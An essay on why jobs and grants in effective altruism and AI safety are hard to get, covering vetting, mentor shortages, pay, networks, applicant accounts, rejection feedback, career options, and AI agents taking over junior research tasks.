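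An Open Philanthropy grantmaker thought Alfrink was partly right. Funders had already made the easy grants, and each new one took more work, such as checking a confusing proposal, advising an inexperienced team or persuading it to pursue a different goal. Some of this work is closer to management than to vetting, so a faster test won't be enough for an applicant who needs help sharpening a vague idea.

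Another reply argued that senior experts' time was the scarcest resource, because grantmakers have to consult them about unfamiliar proposals, so hiring more grantmakers would help less than one might expect. Someone else doubted this, because venture capitalists seldom know as much as the experts in a field and still invest, largely based on their assessment of the founders. The amount of vetting a funder needs also depends on its standards, since a funder with no standards would need no vetting. The same rejection can therefore be described as the result of "too little vetting" or "too high a bar".

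### Too few people to supervise

Even an employer with perfect hiring tests would need someone to train its new hires. Kidd, a co-director of MATS, has argued that training a researcher takes a long time, that many people drop out, and that the work often requires an apprenticeship because mentors can't write down everything they know. Kidd also says that when MATS was accepting about 15% of applicants, many of those it rejected were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

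A simple model shows why a shortage of mentors is slow to correct itself. In the model, a field starts with 100 senior researchers. Each takes on one junior a year and trains them for two years, so each has two juniors at a time and 100 places open every year. A quarter of the juniors who finish become seniors, and nobody retires. In the first year, the number of seniors, and therefore of places, grows by 25% to 125. Growth then settles at about 21% a year, because the larger groups of juniors need two years to finish. Meanwhile, the number of applicants starts at 1,000 and doubles every year.

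| Year | Places opening | Applicants | Chance of a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 | 125 | 2,000 | 6.3% |
| 2 | 150 | 4,000 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 181 | 8,000 | 2.3% |

An applicant's chances fall by more than a third each year, even though the field is growing fast and nobody has raised the standard. Better training alone can't fix this. Even if every junior became a senior, the number of places would eventually grow by only about 62% a year, while applications double each year.

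The actual figures are milder than the model's. If places grew by 21% a year, like the technical workforce, the rise in applications to MATS's summer programme would have barely changed applicants' chances in 2025 and cut them by a fifth in 2026. (The model's 21% matches only by coincidence, since its numbers are invented.) *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* reports that the number of technical organisations is growing by 24% a year, slightly faster than their staff, so the average organisation isn't getting bigger. This could be because existing teams have trouble absorbing people, but it could also mean that founders find it easy to raise money.

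If this explanation is right, there should be a queue of junior applicants alongside vacancies for senior people, and MATS's interviewees described this pattern in 2025. But in winter 2024–25, MATS received far more requests for fellows from would-be mentors than it had places, so willing supervisors aren't always scarce.

A field can also gain supervisors by recruiting professors and experienced engineers, whom the model leaves out, or when people found new organisations. Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) argues that the field gives researchers and prolific writers more status than people who start and run things, and that this drives potential founders away. Kidd is a founder and acknowledges the conflict of interest.

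Some applicants regard the lack of managers as a choice. Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why organisations with money weren't creating more jobs for exceptional candidates. The manager of 80,000 Hours' job board replied that candidates with good credentials often weren't the right fit, and that outsiders underestimate how hard it is to coordinate a larger staff. Nick answered that funders should then pay for middle managers and training. During the pandemic, technology companies that urgently needed people hired fast and taught them on the job.

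This is a fair challenge, and "we can't absorb them" is a weak excuse from an employer that has said it for five years. But the technology companies are a mixed example, because many had large layoffs in 2022 and 2023. Another participant pointed out that a charity should grow only while each new employee adds more than they cost, and that few people in EA know how to expand an organisation quickly without wasting money.

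### Pay, meaning and status

*EA jobs provide scarce non-monetary goods* (Griffes, 2019) explains why paying less probably wouldn't make jobs in effective altruism easier to get. A friend of Milan Griffes had suggested this textbook remedy after a much-discussed 2019 post about a year of failed applications, reasoning that fewer people would apply and the rest would have a better chance. Besides a salary, the jobs offer status within the movement, a sense of purpose, the belief that one is doing nearly as much good as possible, and membership of an admired group. Griffes, a former GiveWell analyst, noticed at parties that people gave a GiveWell employee more of their attention, even one in an entry-level job.

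Dur found, in research on jobs that people consider useless, that most workers care about having a socially useful job. van der Meer and Wielers, using two large surveys from 2015, found that people in non-commercial organisations consider their work more meaningful than people in commercial ones do. If meaning is part of the reward, a charity can offer a lower salary and still attract applicants. But Cassar and Meier stress in a 2018 article on meaningful work that not everyone cares about meaning, so a charity that relies on it will attract some kinds of people more than others.

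Lower pay therefore may not cause the same shortage at every level. Suppose a graduate could earn $70,000 elsewhere, an experienced manager could earn $300,000, and each values the meaning and status of an EA job at $30,000 a year. If a charity offers the graduate $80,000 and the manager $150,000, then counting that $30,000, the graduate is $40,000 better off taking the job and the manager is $120,000 worse off. Many such graduates would apply for the junior post at any salary above $40,000, while the manager wouldn't accept less than $270,000.

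*A framework for thinking about the EA labor market* (Behar, 2019) made much the same argument without these numbers. It added that experienced people more often have children and mortgages, while status and belonging probably mean more to the young. Behar proposed calling an organisation talent-constrained only if it pays competitively and still can't find the people it needs. By that definition, the imaginary Organisation A would have to show that its pay was competitive before it could call itself talent-constrained.

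Charities in general may be slow to make such adjustments. Behar cites an analysis of more than 27,000 American nonprofits, in which chief executives' pay depended strongly on what similar-sized organisations paid and only modestly on performance. Behar also reports that the median Stanford MBA earned $400,000 at age 38, while the average head of a hunger charity earned $84,000. A pay cut of $316,000 a year would put off many people who care about hunger, although business school graduates aren't a random sample of potential charity leaders.

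Not everyone agrees that EA pays too little. *Jobs at EA organizations are overpaid, here is why* claims that many entry-level salaries are significantly higher than what the same candidates could earn elsewhere, though its author concedes this is only a personal observation. Both complaints are correct in the example above, where the graduate's salary is higher than it needs to be to fill the post and the manager's is too low.

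A modest pay cut would probably still leave far more applicants than jobs. Griffes guessed that cutting pay by $10,000 to $15,000 would have reduced Open Philanthropy's applicant pool from 800 to between 500 and 600. A reader calculated that this meant a 1% cut in pay would reduce applications by 1–2%. Even at 2%, if the relationship held at every pay level, Open Philanthropy would have had to cut salaries by about 92% before only five people applied for its five jobs. Those five might not have been the people it wanted, either. A staff member at 80,000 Hours warned that lower pay might put off the most experienced applicants first, because they are the most selective about jobs.

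Raising salaries seems to do less for suitable hires than for applications. The leader who estimated in 2017 that 50% higher pay might increase hiring by 10% was in effect saying that a 1% rise yields only 0.2% more hires. Both figures are guesses by people with no special data. (There has been one accidental experiment. A project at the EA Hotel, a house in England where people doing unpaid EA work could live cheaply, offered a full-time job that paid only bed and board and got ten applications. It later advertised a job with a negative salary, for which nobody had applied at the time of writing.)

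If status is part of what attracts applicants, competition should be strongest at the employers that people in the movement admire most. In the EA Forum discussion *Replaceability concerns and possible responses*, a participant who knew something about animal advocacy thought jobs in that field were much less competitive than jobs at organisations with an EA label. This fits the explanation but is only one person's impression, and Ball's 300 to 400 rivals for some animal welfare posts are evidence against it.

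### Looking among people one already knows

MATS's interviewees explained that employers who can't risk a bad hire rely on references from people they trust. This saves each employer time, but when many employers do it, suitable applicants can seem scarcer than they are.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 500 applicants were suitable. Perhaps only ten of those 50 have worked with someone employers know. If eight employers have two vacancies each and all insist on a trusted reference, only those ten people are eligible for the sixteen posts, and at least six posts stay vacant. The employers will honestly report that good candidates are scarce and that they keep losing them to one another, even though the other 40 suitable people apply everywhere and are rejected.

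Fellowships add to the ten, which may be a large part of their value, since a MATS place comes with a mentor. But fellowships also have to choose among strangers, so some of the problem moves to an earlier stage.

Experience within the movement can work like a reference. In the 2026 discussion, someone who had talked to many mid-career professionals said that EA employers prefer a couple of years in an EA job to much longer experience with more responsibility elsewhere. Another participant quoted a Google executive who, in 2013, preferred curious people who could learn over deep experts, arguing that experts tend to repeat what they have seen before. A third replied that Google then had almost 50,000 staff and could take more risk on each of them.

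Contacts also tell applicants what an employer or funder wants. In 2021 Alfrink described applying for a grant with an estimated 20% chance of success and receiving a plain rejection, which contained "~0.3 bits of information". A rejection already considered 80% likely provides log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits, less than a third as much as the result of a coin toss. Someone who knows the grantmaker can ask what was wrong and apply again with a better plan. Alfrink suspected that this was why people close to grantmakers so often got funded, an explanation that doesn't require favouritism.

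*Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) lists limited networks as one of many proposed bottlenecks, with articles on the subject going back to 2016. There is less evidence on how much networks matter. The records of MATS and Open Philanthropy don't separate the effect of contacts from ability. The right test would be to hire people with equal work-test scores, some with trusted references and some without, and see whether those with references do better in the job. No EA employer seems to have published such a test.

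### Which explanations apply to grants, and what money would change

Jobs and grants seem to differ most in supervision. An independent researcher doesn't need a desk or a manager, so a funder can support someone whom no organisation has time to train. But the researcher still needs guidance. The LTFF favoured people who would work with a good mentor, and the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who answered Alfrink spent time advising inexperienced teams. If neither the funder nor a mentor provides guidance, the grant pays for a beginner to work alone for six months.

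An employer with one vacancy has to choose between the best applicant and the next, however similar their ability, while a fund can pay for both. The fund supports applications that clear its bar, and those near the bar differ only slightly, so a little extra money can change the outcome for many applicants at once. This happened at the LTFF in 2023, when it was turning down people it would have funded a year earlier.

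Vetting and personal networks affect grants at least as much as jobs, because a grantmaker usually decides without a trial. Alfrink later proposed something close to a trial, in which a funder would quickly make a small first grant, talk to the recipient for about an hour a month, and stop paying once it no longer believed in the project. An evaluator could follow 80 people this way in 80 hours a month. Recipients would get more feedback than a rejection email contains, but few could rely on income that might stop the next month.

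A grant carries less status than a job at a well-known organisation and usually offers less sense of belonging, so pay probably has to be a bigger part of its appeal. The LTFF's stipends, at about 70% of an industry salary, would suit a recent graduate much better than someone with a family. Higher stipends might attract more experienced people, but the same budget would then fund fewer grants.

More money relieves some of these shortages much faster than others. With an extra $10 million, a fund could make about 260 grants of the LTFF's average size within months, if it had that many applications just below its bar and enough people to read them. It could also hire more evaluators and offer longer paid trials, which would give people without contacts a chance to show their work. Money can't make people's abilities more equal, but higher salaries can draw some of the most able people away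 from other careers.

An organisation that lacks supervisors would get much less from the same sum. With $10 million, it could hire 100 junior researchers for a year at $100,000 each, but it shouldn't hire any if its seniors already have as many juniors as they can manage. Suppose it recruits new seniors from industry at $500,000 a year and gives each of them two juniors. Each team then costs $700,000 a year, so the money pays for 14 teams with 28 junior posts. If each junior trains for two years, those posts produce 14 openings a year. If the 14 seniors come from other safety organisations instead of industry, the field gains no supervisors, and their old teams have to find new ones.

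## What applicants report about searching for work

A jobseeker's account covers every vacancy they tried for, so it includes burdens that don't appear in any one employer's records. The best-known account, *After one year of applying for EA jobs* (February 2019), started the public argument about how hard these jobs are to get. Its writer had come 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had eight peer-reviewed publications. They used a pseudonym to keep future employers outside EA from finding the post.

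### Twenty applications and no offer

In 12 months the writer applied for 20 positions and got no offers. They were all in work on the long-term future, building the movement or making grants, so the account doesn't cover global health or animal welfare. These are some of the entries:

| Position | How far it got | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Research Scholars Programme, Future of Humanity Institute | Rejected after the second work test | 50 |
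| Early-career biosecurity grant, Open Philanthropy | No grant | 40 |
| Chief of staff to the philosopher Will MacAskill | No offer after a two-day trial | 32 |
| Head of research operations, Global Priorities Institute | No offer after a trial in person | 32 |
| Research analyst, Open Philanthropy | Rejected after a work test | 22 |
| Research analyst, Center for Health Security | Employer hired nobody | 10 |
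| Researcher, Nuclear Threat Initiative | No reply | 1 |

The full list totals 298 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks, and the first four rows make up more than half of that. The writer thought the total would roughly double if it included finding vacancies, choosing between them and researching visas. Only four of the 20 processes paid anything. The writer abandoned three of the 20, one because of visa problems.

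The writer complained mainly that what the movement seemed to tell people didn't match what happened when they acted on it. The writer had understood that their old plans, such as working for Doctors Without Borders, weren't good enough, that money was no longer scarce, and that the movement badly needed people. After 20 applications, the message seemed to be "we meant capable people. Not you." The writer conceded that nobody had literally said any of this.

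Two people who had been hired replied with their own records. One had spent 16 hours on the same Open Philanthropy test as the writer and also failed it, but had got into the Research Scholars Programme after spending 30 hours on the application. They had spent about 101 hours on applications in 2018 and at least as much time on the rest of the career change. They could afford this because they had more than $10,000 in savings and could move back in with their parents.

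The other applicant spent about 70 hours on interviews and tests over five months, for which employers paid $1,530, and then did a 60-hour trial at CEA for about $1,500 more. CEA hired them. They found the process fair and partly useful. Open Philanthropy had referred them to CEA and reused tests they had already done for GiveWell. Vox, the only one of these employers outside EA, asked for the most unpaid work.

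The people who got jobs also spent weeks applying. Another reader pointed out that scientists with doctorates often search for months, and that some apply for more than 50 professorships. Long searches therefore happen outside EA too, but applicants for professorships can reuse much of their material, while EA applicants have to do each new work test from scratch.

Muehlhauser, who had run Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, was sorry about the writer's experience. He said people shouldn't hold back from applying for fear of wasting the organisation's time, because staff with too many applications could reject a larger share at each stage. This doesn't protect applicants' time, which Muehlhauser acknowledged was a separate concern.

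These accounts are good evidence of how hard applying can be, but poor evidence of the usual odds, because people with a striking story have more reason to write about it than someone who got a job on the third attempt. The EA Forum's *Rejections* page lists more than 30 posts, and the 2019 account has by far the highest score. Even the two successful applicants published their figures only because someone else had described failing.

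### What surveys of applicants add

The 2019 EA Survey, an annual questionnaire for people in the movement, reached a much broader group. Of the 1,756 people who answered a question about what kept them from getting more involved, 29% said there weren't enough jobs that suited them, and 23% said it was too hard to get an EA job. They could choose several answers, so the two groups overlap. The survey didn't define "EA job", and about half of those who said it was too hard to get one weren't planning to work at an EA nonprofit. Of all the respondents who were planning to work at one, 36% said it was too hard to get an EA job.

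The survey also included 607 people who had never worked at an EA organisation but had applied to one or planned to work at one, and 296 who had worked at one. Many of the 607 may not have applied yet, so these figures don't mean that one in three applicants succeeded. But there were clearly far more people hoping for these jobs than there were posts. About a fifth of those planning to work at an EA organisation had no other career path in mind, so repeated rejections would have left them without a plan.

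A mid-career professional who had applied for 17 EA jobs without getting one surveyed other jobseekers about their search and published the results in 2024. She advertised the short survey in August and September 2023 in two EA Slack groups and two online groups run by careers organisations. She got 91 responses and interviewed 19 of the respondents for about 15 minutes each. They had been searching for between a month and three years, and for four months on average.

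Of the 84 people who described how they felt about their search, 75 (89%) mentioned something negative, such as stress, frustration or hopelessness, and only five mentioned anything positive. These figures may not hold for EA applicants in general, because the researcher recruited from places where people go for help with their careers, and anyone who had found a job quickly would have had little reason to answer. Some of the distress presumably comes with any job search.

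Several interviewees called hiring a "black box" even when the employer had listed every stage in advance, because they didn't know how it chose between candidates. They also couldn't tell what "entry level" meant, since employers asked for a doctorate or ten years' experience for some of these jobs. Some interviewees wondered whether a job was real when the employer advertised it again after hundreds of people had applied. Work tests were hardest for people who couldn't take time away from a job or family. One interviewee had no reliable computer or internet connection at home and could apply only from work.

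Many applicants said their biggest problem was not knowing why they had been turned down, so they couldn't tell whether to write better cover letters, meet more people or learn more about the subject. Those who asked for feedback mostly got compliments, which didn't help them decide.

Some interviewees believed they needed a degree from somewhere like Harvard or Oxford. In the 2019 survey, however, people who had worked at an EA organisation were slightly less likely to have attended a top-20 university (17%) than everyone else (20%). But many of the others had never applied, so employers could still have favoured famous universities among applicants.

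### Accounts from 2024 to 2026

*On failing to get EA jobs* (Ávila, 2024), another pseudonymous account, lists 18 rejections, mostly from AI safety jobs and internships and mostly in the first round. Ávila had applied to programmes designed for beginners and was surprised to do so badly. By June, two months after the post, Ávila had received about nine more rejections and three acceptances. Readers of the original post would have counted Ávila among the people who couldn't get in, though the search was nearly over.

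A recruiter who joined Ambitious Impact in 2025 had applied to 16 EA organisations and spent more than 100 hours on the search. The recruiter had already held four part-time EA roles and sat on an EA charity's board for two years. The two people hired in 2018 spent a similar number of hours, although three people are too few to establish a trend.

The recruiter's manager said some good applicants keep failing because different hiring managers often reach surprisingly similar judgements. A candidate may pass the early stages everywhere, then be rejected at the end each time for lacking the same quality. If they apply for more jobs, they mainly get more work tests. Their tenth rejection may teach them little that the fifth didn't, unless someone explains it.

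Applicants who report failing to find a job may still have received an offer. In July 2025 Ball published a list of 22 EA jobs applied for since January, about half of which had led to an interview, a work test or some other interest. Ball had also received an informal offer of a job paying slightly more than the minimum wage, which wasn't enough to cover a mortgage and support two dependants. Ball was living in Innsbruck and could take only remote jobs. A single person in London with the same record might have been employed by then.

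*An AI safety career switch postmortem* (Chalk, 2026) describes a failed attempt to move into AI safety work. After five years as a software developer in Canada, Chalk took a master's degree in international affairs, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises and did a government internship. Chalk then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report. None of these applications led to an interview, and Chalk gave up after a year.

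Officials and researchers had told Chalk "wow, you sound super-qualified". Chalk had seen that policymakers and machine-learning researchers misunderstood each other, and had assumed there would be jobs for people who could explain each group to the other. Chalk later called this "a pretty embarrassing assumption". Employers elsewhere said they needed people with policy experience, but Chalk had little of it, and few of the jobs were in Canada.

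### Unpaid work, visas and people who stop

People may spend months on unpaid work before their first application. In *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* (2026), a freelance web designer describes six months of volunteering, which included redesigning one organisation's website and another's events page. Advisers and people at a conference said that the field needed these skills. By June the designer had some promising leads but no paid safety work, and had spent that time "treating my paid work like a side project".

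The designer had also heard rumours of exploitation. People who are frightened about AI may feel that they ought to make sacrifices, and if they also have to volunteer to get a paid job, an organisation can easily take advantage of them. The evidence is only hearsay, but outsiders do have an incentive to work for free, because volunteering is one of the few ways they can show employers their work.

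Paying for work tests helps people without savings, which Open Philanthropy said in 2019 was one reason it paid. Someone at a poorer organisation answered that payment would make hiring more expensive for groups already short of money. A test can also help people with unimpressive credentials. The person CEA hired in 2018 interviewed badly and preferred tests because they at least produced work that could be reviewed afterwards. A long unpaid test therefore gives outsiders a better chance to prove themselves but excludes those who can't spare the time.

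Applicants can waste effort on jobs that visa rules prevent them from taking. Ávila complained that employers ask applicants where they are allowed to work but don't explain their own requirements. An applicant may not find out until late in the process whether the job requires citizenship or whether the employer would sponsor a visa.

It is hard to say how many people leave EA because they can't find a job in it. In the 2019 survey, about 420 people described someone they knew who had drifted away, and 28% thought a lack of concrete ways to act on the ideas had contributed. Slightly more blamed a lack of interest or bad experiences with other members. These are guesses about other people's motives, and "ways to act" covers more than jobs. Giving up the search is not always a loss, either. One reply to the 2019 account argued that people who took useful work elsewhere would do more good than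 if they kept applying for months.

### Why employers explain so little

*Rethinking application feedback* (Dinesh, 2026) estimates how much time applicants lose collectively. If 100 people apply for a job and each spends two hours on the form, the first stage takes 200 hours. Interviews and tests for the few who advance add only about 44. With 1,000 applicants, the total is 2,440 hours. These figures are assumed rather than measured, but they suggest that most of the time goes into the first stage, after which employers give the least feedback.

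Dinesh proposed that employers automatically tell applicants where they ranked, since many already keep scores. An unsuccessful applicant replied that a rank is useful only at the extremes. Somebody in the 95th percentile can conclude they were unlucky, but somebody in the middle still doesn't know what to change. The ranks may also be less reliable than they look, since scores on an employer's different tests can correlate as weakly as they did at the Effective Altruism Foundation.

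The same applicant doubted that employers had much reason to change, because they benefit from attracting as many people as possible in case one is an unexpected star, while rejected applicants bear most of the burden. Someone replying in the 2025 discussion *Struggling to transition into an EA aligned job* similarly complained that organisations looking for the very best candidate encourage lots of talented people to apply and then reject them.

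Employers most often say they don't give applicants feedback because they lack the time. This is a stronger defence for early rejections than for shortlisted candidates. One organisation told its shortlisted candidates that it had received more than 1,700 applications for a single job and had kept 20. Five minutes of feedback for each of the 1,700 would take about 140 hours, while a 15-minute call with each of the 20 would take five hours.

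Decisions about applicants are sometimes hard to explain, and sometimes there may be no particular reason for them, according to *Reflections on applications, rejections and feedback*. Linsefors (2023) had often assumed that anyone who made a decision could quickly write down why. One employer recalled having three finalists who could all do the job and having to pick one. A manager who had hired chemists disagreed, saying that the successful candidate almost always had or did something specific that the others didn't. If the first employer is right, the honest explanation would often be "it was close, and we had one place", which could at least keep applicants who were narrowly rejected from taking it as a judgment of their ability.

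Another reason employers withhold feedback is that written comments could suggest unlawful discrimination. Ambitious Impact's recruitment director thought that most organisations also feared being quoted out of context, and advised late-stage applicants to ask for a short call instead of written feedback.

Rejection letters from AI safety programmes vary widely. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) compares letters from more than 20 organisations, which the writer and colleagues had received or requested. Almost all invited people to apply again, and nearly half recommended BlueDot's courses, which is frustrating advice for someone who has already taken them. Some letters were only a few sentences long. ML4Good, which runs training camps, had seven versions for different kinds of applicant, including those who were overqualified and those who narrowly missed a place.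 One person who reached the third stage at MATS got long feedback on their work test, and a language model had written much of that feedback. If such feedback is accurate, it weakens the argument that employers have no time to provide it.

General feedback takes even less effort. *Giving scalable feedback to job applicants* reports that the recruiter for a director's job at ENAIS, a European AI safety network, sent the same email of advice to everyone rejected at an early stage, and that several recipients were grateful.

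Employers could also publish the backgrounds of successful applicants, as Ávila suggested, but a survey researcher warned that this can mislead people. Suppose 800 of 1,000 applicants have doctorates, and the employer hires 2% of both those with doctorates and those without. It hires 16 people with doctorates and four without, so 80% of its new staff have a doctorate even though having one didn't improve their chances. Publishing the success rate for each group would avoid this mistake. But a higher rate for people with doctorates might reflect research skills that some people without one also have, and the figure could discourage them from applying.

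Feedback can also benefit the employer. Ambitious Impact once rejected a finalist for its charity-founding programme partly because the person seemed to have no start-up experience. In the feedback call, the finalist mentioned having run a start-up.

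## What the scarcity means for early-career decisions

After a run of unexplained rejections, an applicant has to choose between sending more applications and doing something else for a while. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in May 2026, Todd advised people who want to work on AI risk to first take a short course, then ask people in the field how best to spend the next three months, then apply for as many jobs and fellowships as they can and put any spare time into a project they can show employers. If no offers come, he suggests spending a year or two learning a useful skill elsewhere, or helping from an existing job, partly by donating.

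### Twenty more applications

Sending more applications is the easiest option to try, because people can do it while keeping their jobs. If the outcomes were independent, 20 applications with a 2% success rate each would give a 33% chance of at least one offer. At a 0.5% success rate, the chance would be about 10%.

In practice every employer sees the same CV, so the true figure depends on how unevenly success is spread. In each row below, 2% of all applications succeed:

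| Success rates per application | Share of people with an offer after 20 applications |
|---|---|
| 2% for everyone | 33% |
| 11% for one person in ten, 1% for the rest | 25% |
| 20% for one person in ten, 0% for the rest | 10% |

The share falls because more of the offers go to people who already have an offer. In the middle row, the stronger tenth have a 90% chance of an offer and everyone else has an 18% chance.

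Applicants don't know which group they belong to, but each rejection is evidence that they are in the weaker one. Somebody in the middle row starts with a 10% probability of being in the stronger group. After 20 rejections, that probability falls to about 1.3%, and the chance that the next application succeeds falls from 2% to 1.1%. By then, changing the application probably helps more than sending it again unchanged.

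How far past applications got also helps in estimating the chance of success. Suppose someone reached the last stage in four of 20 attempts, each time with three other finalists. A rough estimate of their chance per application is 4/20 × 1/4, or 5%, which gives a 64% chance of at least one offer from another 20. That is too optimistic if every employer rejected them for the same weakness, but they have much better reason to continue than someone who never got past the application form.

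One EA Forum commenter suggested comparing the time an application takes with its expected benefit. If an offer is worth $20,000 more than the applicant's next-best option and the chance of getting it is 1%, applying is worth $200, or ten hours at $20 an hour. The rejected medical graduate of 2019 spent more than that, about 15 hours per application. But a long test comes only after the employer has rejected many other applicants. If one applicant in ten gets that far, the chance of an offer at that stage is 10%, and the test is worth up to 100 hours on the same assumptions. It therefore makes sense to fill in short forms fairly freely and to be wary mainly of employers who ask for a lot of work at the start.

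### A fellowship or an ordinary job

A fellowship offers a reference from someone employers trust, which many rejected applicants lack. MATS accepted under 6% of applicants for summer 2026, but candidates with unusual backgrounds do get in. One mathematics and computer science graduate with no machine-learning experience on their résumé won a place for autumn 2026, despite rejections from eight of the nine MATS streams they applied to and from two other fellowships. They spent 35–40 hours on the application, more than half of it on essays for the streams, and thought 24 would have been enough.

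The graduate had a few days to accept the MATS fellowship, and left a master's programme at Carnegie Mellon for 12 weeks of guaranteed work. This may well have been a good decision, since MATS extends many fellowships and the graduate's mentors are at OpenAI, but someone with a permanent job or a visa tied to their studies would be giving up more. We also don't know how much a fellowship improves a career.

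Some of the employers MATS interviewed suggested a cheaper format, a four-week trial meant only for hiring. They thought it would let them screen four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship, though it would produce less research. Someone with a job might be able to take four weeks' leave for it.

An ordinary job provides a salary, a manager, and skills that stay valuable even if EA never hires the person. Todd's example is Jess Whittlestone, who wanted to remain a philosopher but went to work on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, and later became head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. In another case, an evolutionary psychologist retrained in data science after rejections from several EA employers, then spent three years as an AI consultant. A meeting at an EA conference in 2023 led to a research job at Bryant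 Research, which studies alternative proteins and animal advocacy, and the psychologist later became its research director.

People chose these stories because they ended well. Replying to the psychologist's story, a jobseeker with more than nine years' experience outside EA said that employers seemed to prefer younger people who had grown up in the movement, but admitted this was only an impression. Switching later also takes a lot of work. Chapman, an urban planning consultant, began moving into work on existential risks at 57. By the end of 2024, Chapman had spent about 740 hours on the change, including courses, meetings with about 140 people and 21 job applications.

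Employers told 80,000 Hours that they were short of people in operations, management and human resources, and Todd adds communications and policy. Because research groups lack managers, two years of managing people in an ordinary company probably helps a later application more than two years of writing code alone, even for someone who hopes to do research.

### Working before anyone offers a job

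*Stop Applying And Get To Work* argues for giving up applications altogether. Its writer spent about seven months of 2025 mostly applying for AI safety jobs and fellowships, and concluded that this was practice at looking competent. The writer advises people to choose the risk they most want to reduce, find out who is already working on it, and offer those people specific help. The advice is for people who expect advanced AI soon, can motivate themselves and have enough money to live on.

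The best evidence that volunteering can lead to a job is the case of Bryce Robertson. After Robertson had helped competently for some time, the person then running Alignment Ecosystem Development handed Robertson the organisation, whose grant application had divided the LTFF's managers. The writer assumes that employers would rather hire someone they have seen at work than run a hiring round. This fits what employers told MATS, but an organisation needs money and a vacancy before it can hire even an excellent volunteer.

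An independent grant also pays for work that shows research ability, and grant applications have succeeded more often than job applications. A finished paper or useful tool gives strangers something to judge besides a CV. Grants suit people who already have a well-defined project and someone to criticise it.

Without a supervisor, a beginner can lose months before the research starts. One reader of *Stop Applying And Get To Work* was too overwhelmed by the choice of problems to form a preference. Another spent a long time working out which scenarios and interventions mattered most before noticing that "not specializing was slowly killing me". A manager could have given either of them a problem in the first week. The writer had lived at the EA Hotel among other people working on AI safety, which provides company and some criticism that somebody working alone at home has to arrange.

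Early-career researchers can also run out of money. One reader recommended saving enough to last at least six months longer than planned, and preferably a year longer. A person who spends $3,000 a month and wants six months for research would then need $36,000 to $54,000. Another reader had worked full time on reducing AI risk for five years without a salary and had used up most of their savings. Others pointed out that people with children, student loans or no family support can't rely on savings this way, and one had seen people pressured to leave jobs or degrees to prove their commitment.

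Several people who replied suggested doing the work alongside a job instead. One thought most people can find four to eight hours a week. Six hours a week for 50 weeks is 300 hours, about as long as the 2019 jobseeker spent on 20 applications and more than 60% of the hours in a 12-week MATS fellowship. One reader had organised mentoring programmes and led a project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, while employed, but still wanted to apply for suitable jobs because one would give them 40 hours a week for safety work.

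I'd expect part-time work to be the better choice for most people.

Trying an independent project before giving up a salary shows whether someone can choose and finish one unaided, and little is lost if it fails. This suits some fields less well. A reader warned that people who try policy advocacy without contacts or experience may achieve nothing or do harm.

### Founding, grantmaking and donating

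A founder can create research jobs instead of competing for them. AI safety has donors looking for projects and too few organisations that can hire, so a good new organisation might find money more easily in late 2026 than at any time since 2022. But founders have to supervise other people, and employers reject some applicants because those applicants still need supervision themselves. Assessing a founder with no track record also takes time, and funders are short of it. Nobody seems to have published how often new AI safety organisations survive, so the risk is hard to estimate. One person who replied to *Stop Applying And Get To Work* advised against unpaid independent work as a first job and recommended at least six months with a boss, which seems even more sensible for someone who plans to become a boss.

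Grantmaking has a similar appeal, because one good grantmaker can help fund many researchers. Jake Mendel of Coefficient Giving has written that "even junior grantmakers can help develop" its strategy for technical safety. But a campaigner for more grantmakers, who was starting a service to advise donors, thought people early in their careers probably lacked the judgement to set a funding agenda. She thought they could still look for neglected areas, interview applicants and recruit founders.

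There are very few grantmaking jobs. If 30 to 60 people seriously evaluate AI safety grants, doubling their number would create 30 to 60 jobs. By comparison, 2,203 people applied to a single round of MATS. Outside AI safety, a new one-year programme called Fieldshaper offers trainees a $125,000 stipend and $1 million to grant in farm animal welfare, global health or philanthropic infrastructure.

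People can earn to give without anyone's approval. Todd argued in 2015 that fewer people should do it, but in 2026 he objected to the idea that money can't achieve anything in AI safety. He cited METR, which measures what AI systems can do and told him it had about 30 excellent projects but only enough staff for one or two in the next quarter. AI companies pay huge salaries to the people METR needs, so Todd thinks donations would help it compete for them. METR's backlog is also evidence of a staff shortage, and a donation helps only if the higher pay attracts someone who would otherwise have done less useful work.

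A software engineer who gives $20,000 a year adds almost nothing to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, but could pay for about half of an average LTFF grant. The money may have more effect at lobbying groups that large foundations can't easily support. But not everyone can choose this path. The jobseeker with nine years' experience pointed out that someone who has raised funds for charities for 14 years can't suddenly become a highly paid executive.

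People who can save money might also fund their own research later. One participant in the *Stop Applying And Get To Work* discussion called this the most cost-effective donation for people with good judgement. Another replied that funding somebody else now would be better, because the work would happen years sooner and a grantmaker might already have endorsed that person. The reply is persuasive when nobody else has assessed the saver's research.

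### AI and junior research work

AI agents already do some of the work that junior researchers used to learn on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the coding tasks for the software that runs finished models.

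These percentages cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so they don't mean that agents can do 46% of a researcher's job. People also had to help with more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while a MATS fellow's stipend is $320 per working day. An employer willing to spend that much on agents may prefer them to a junior researcher because they start immediately and don't need a mentor for two years, and presumably not because they are cheaper.

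The hiring managers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected less demand for junior technical execution within two to five years. They had found that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools because they recognise and correct badly designed code, while juniors often accept code that someone has to rewrite later. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. These are forecasts, and MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked whether the predictions in its 2024 report came true. OpenAI's figures suggest that the newer forecast may come true early.

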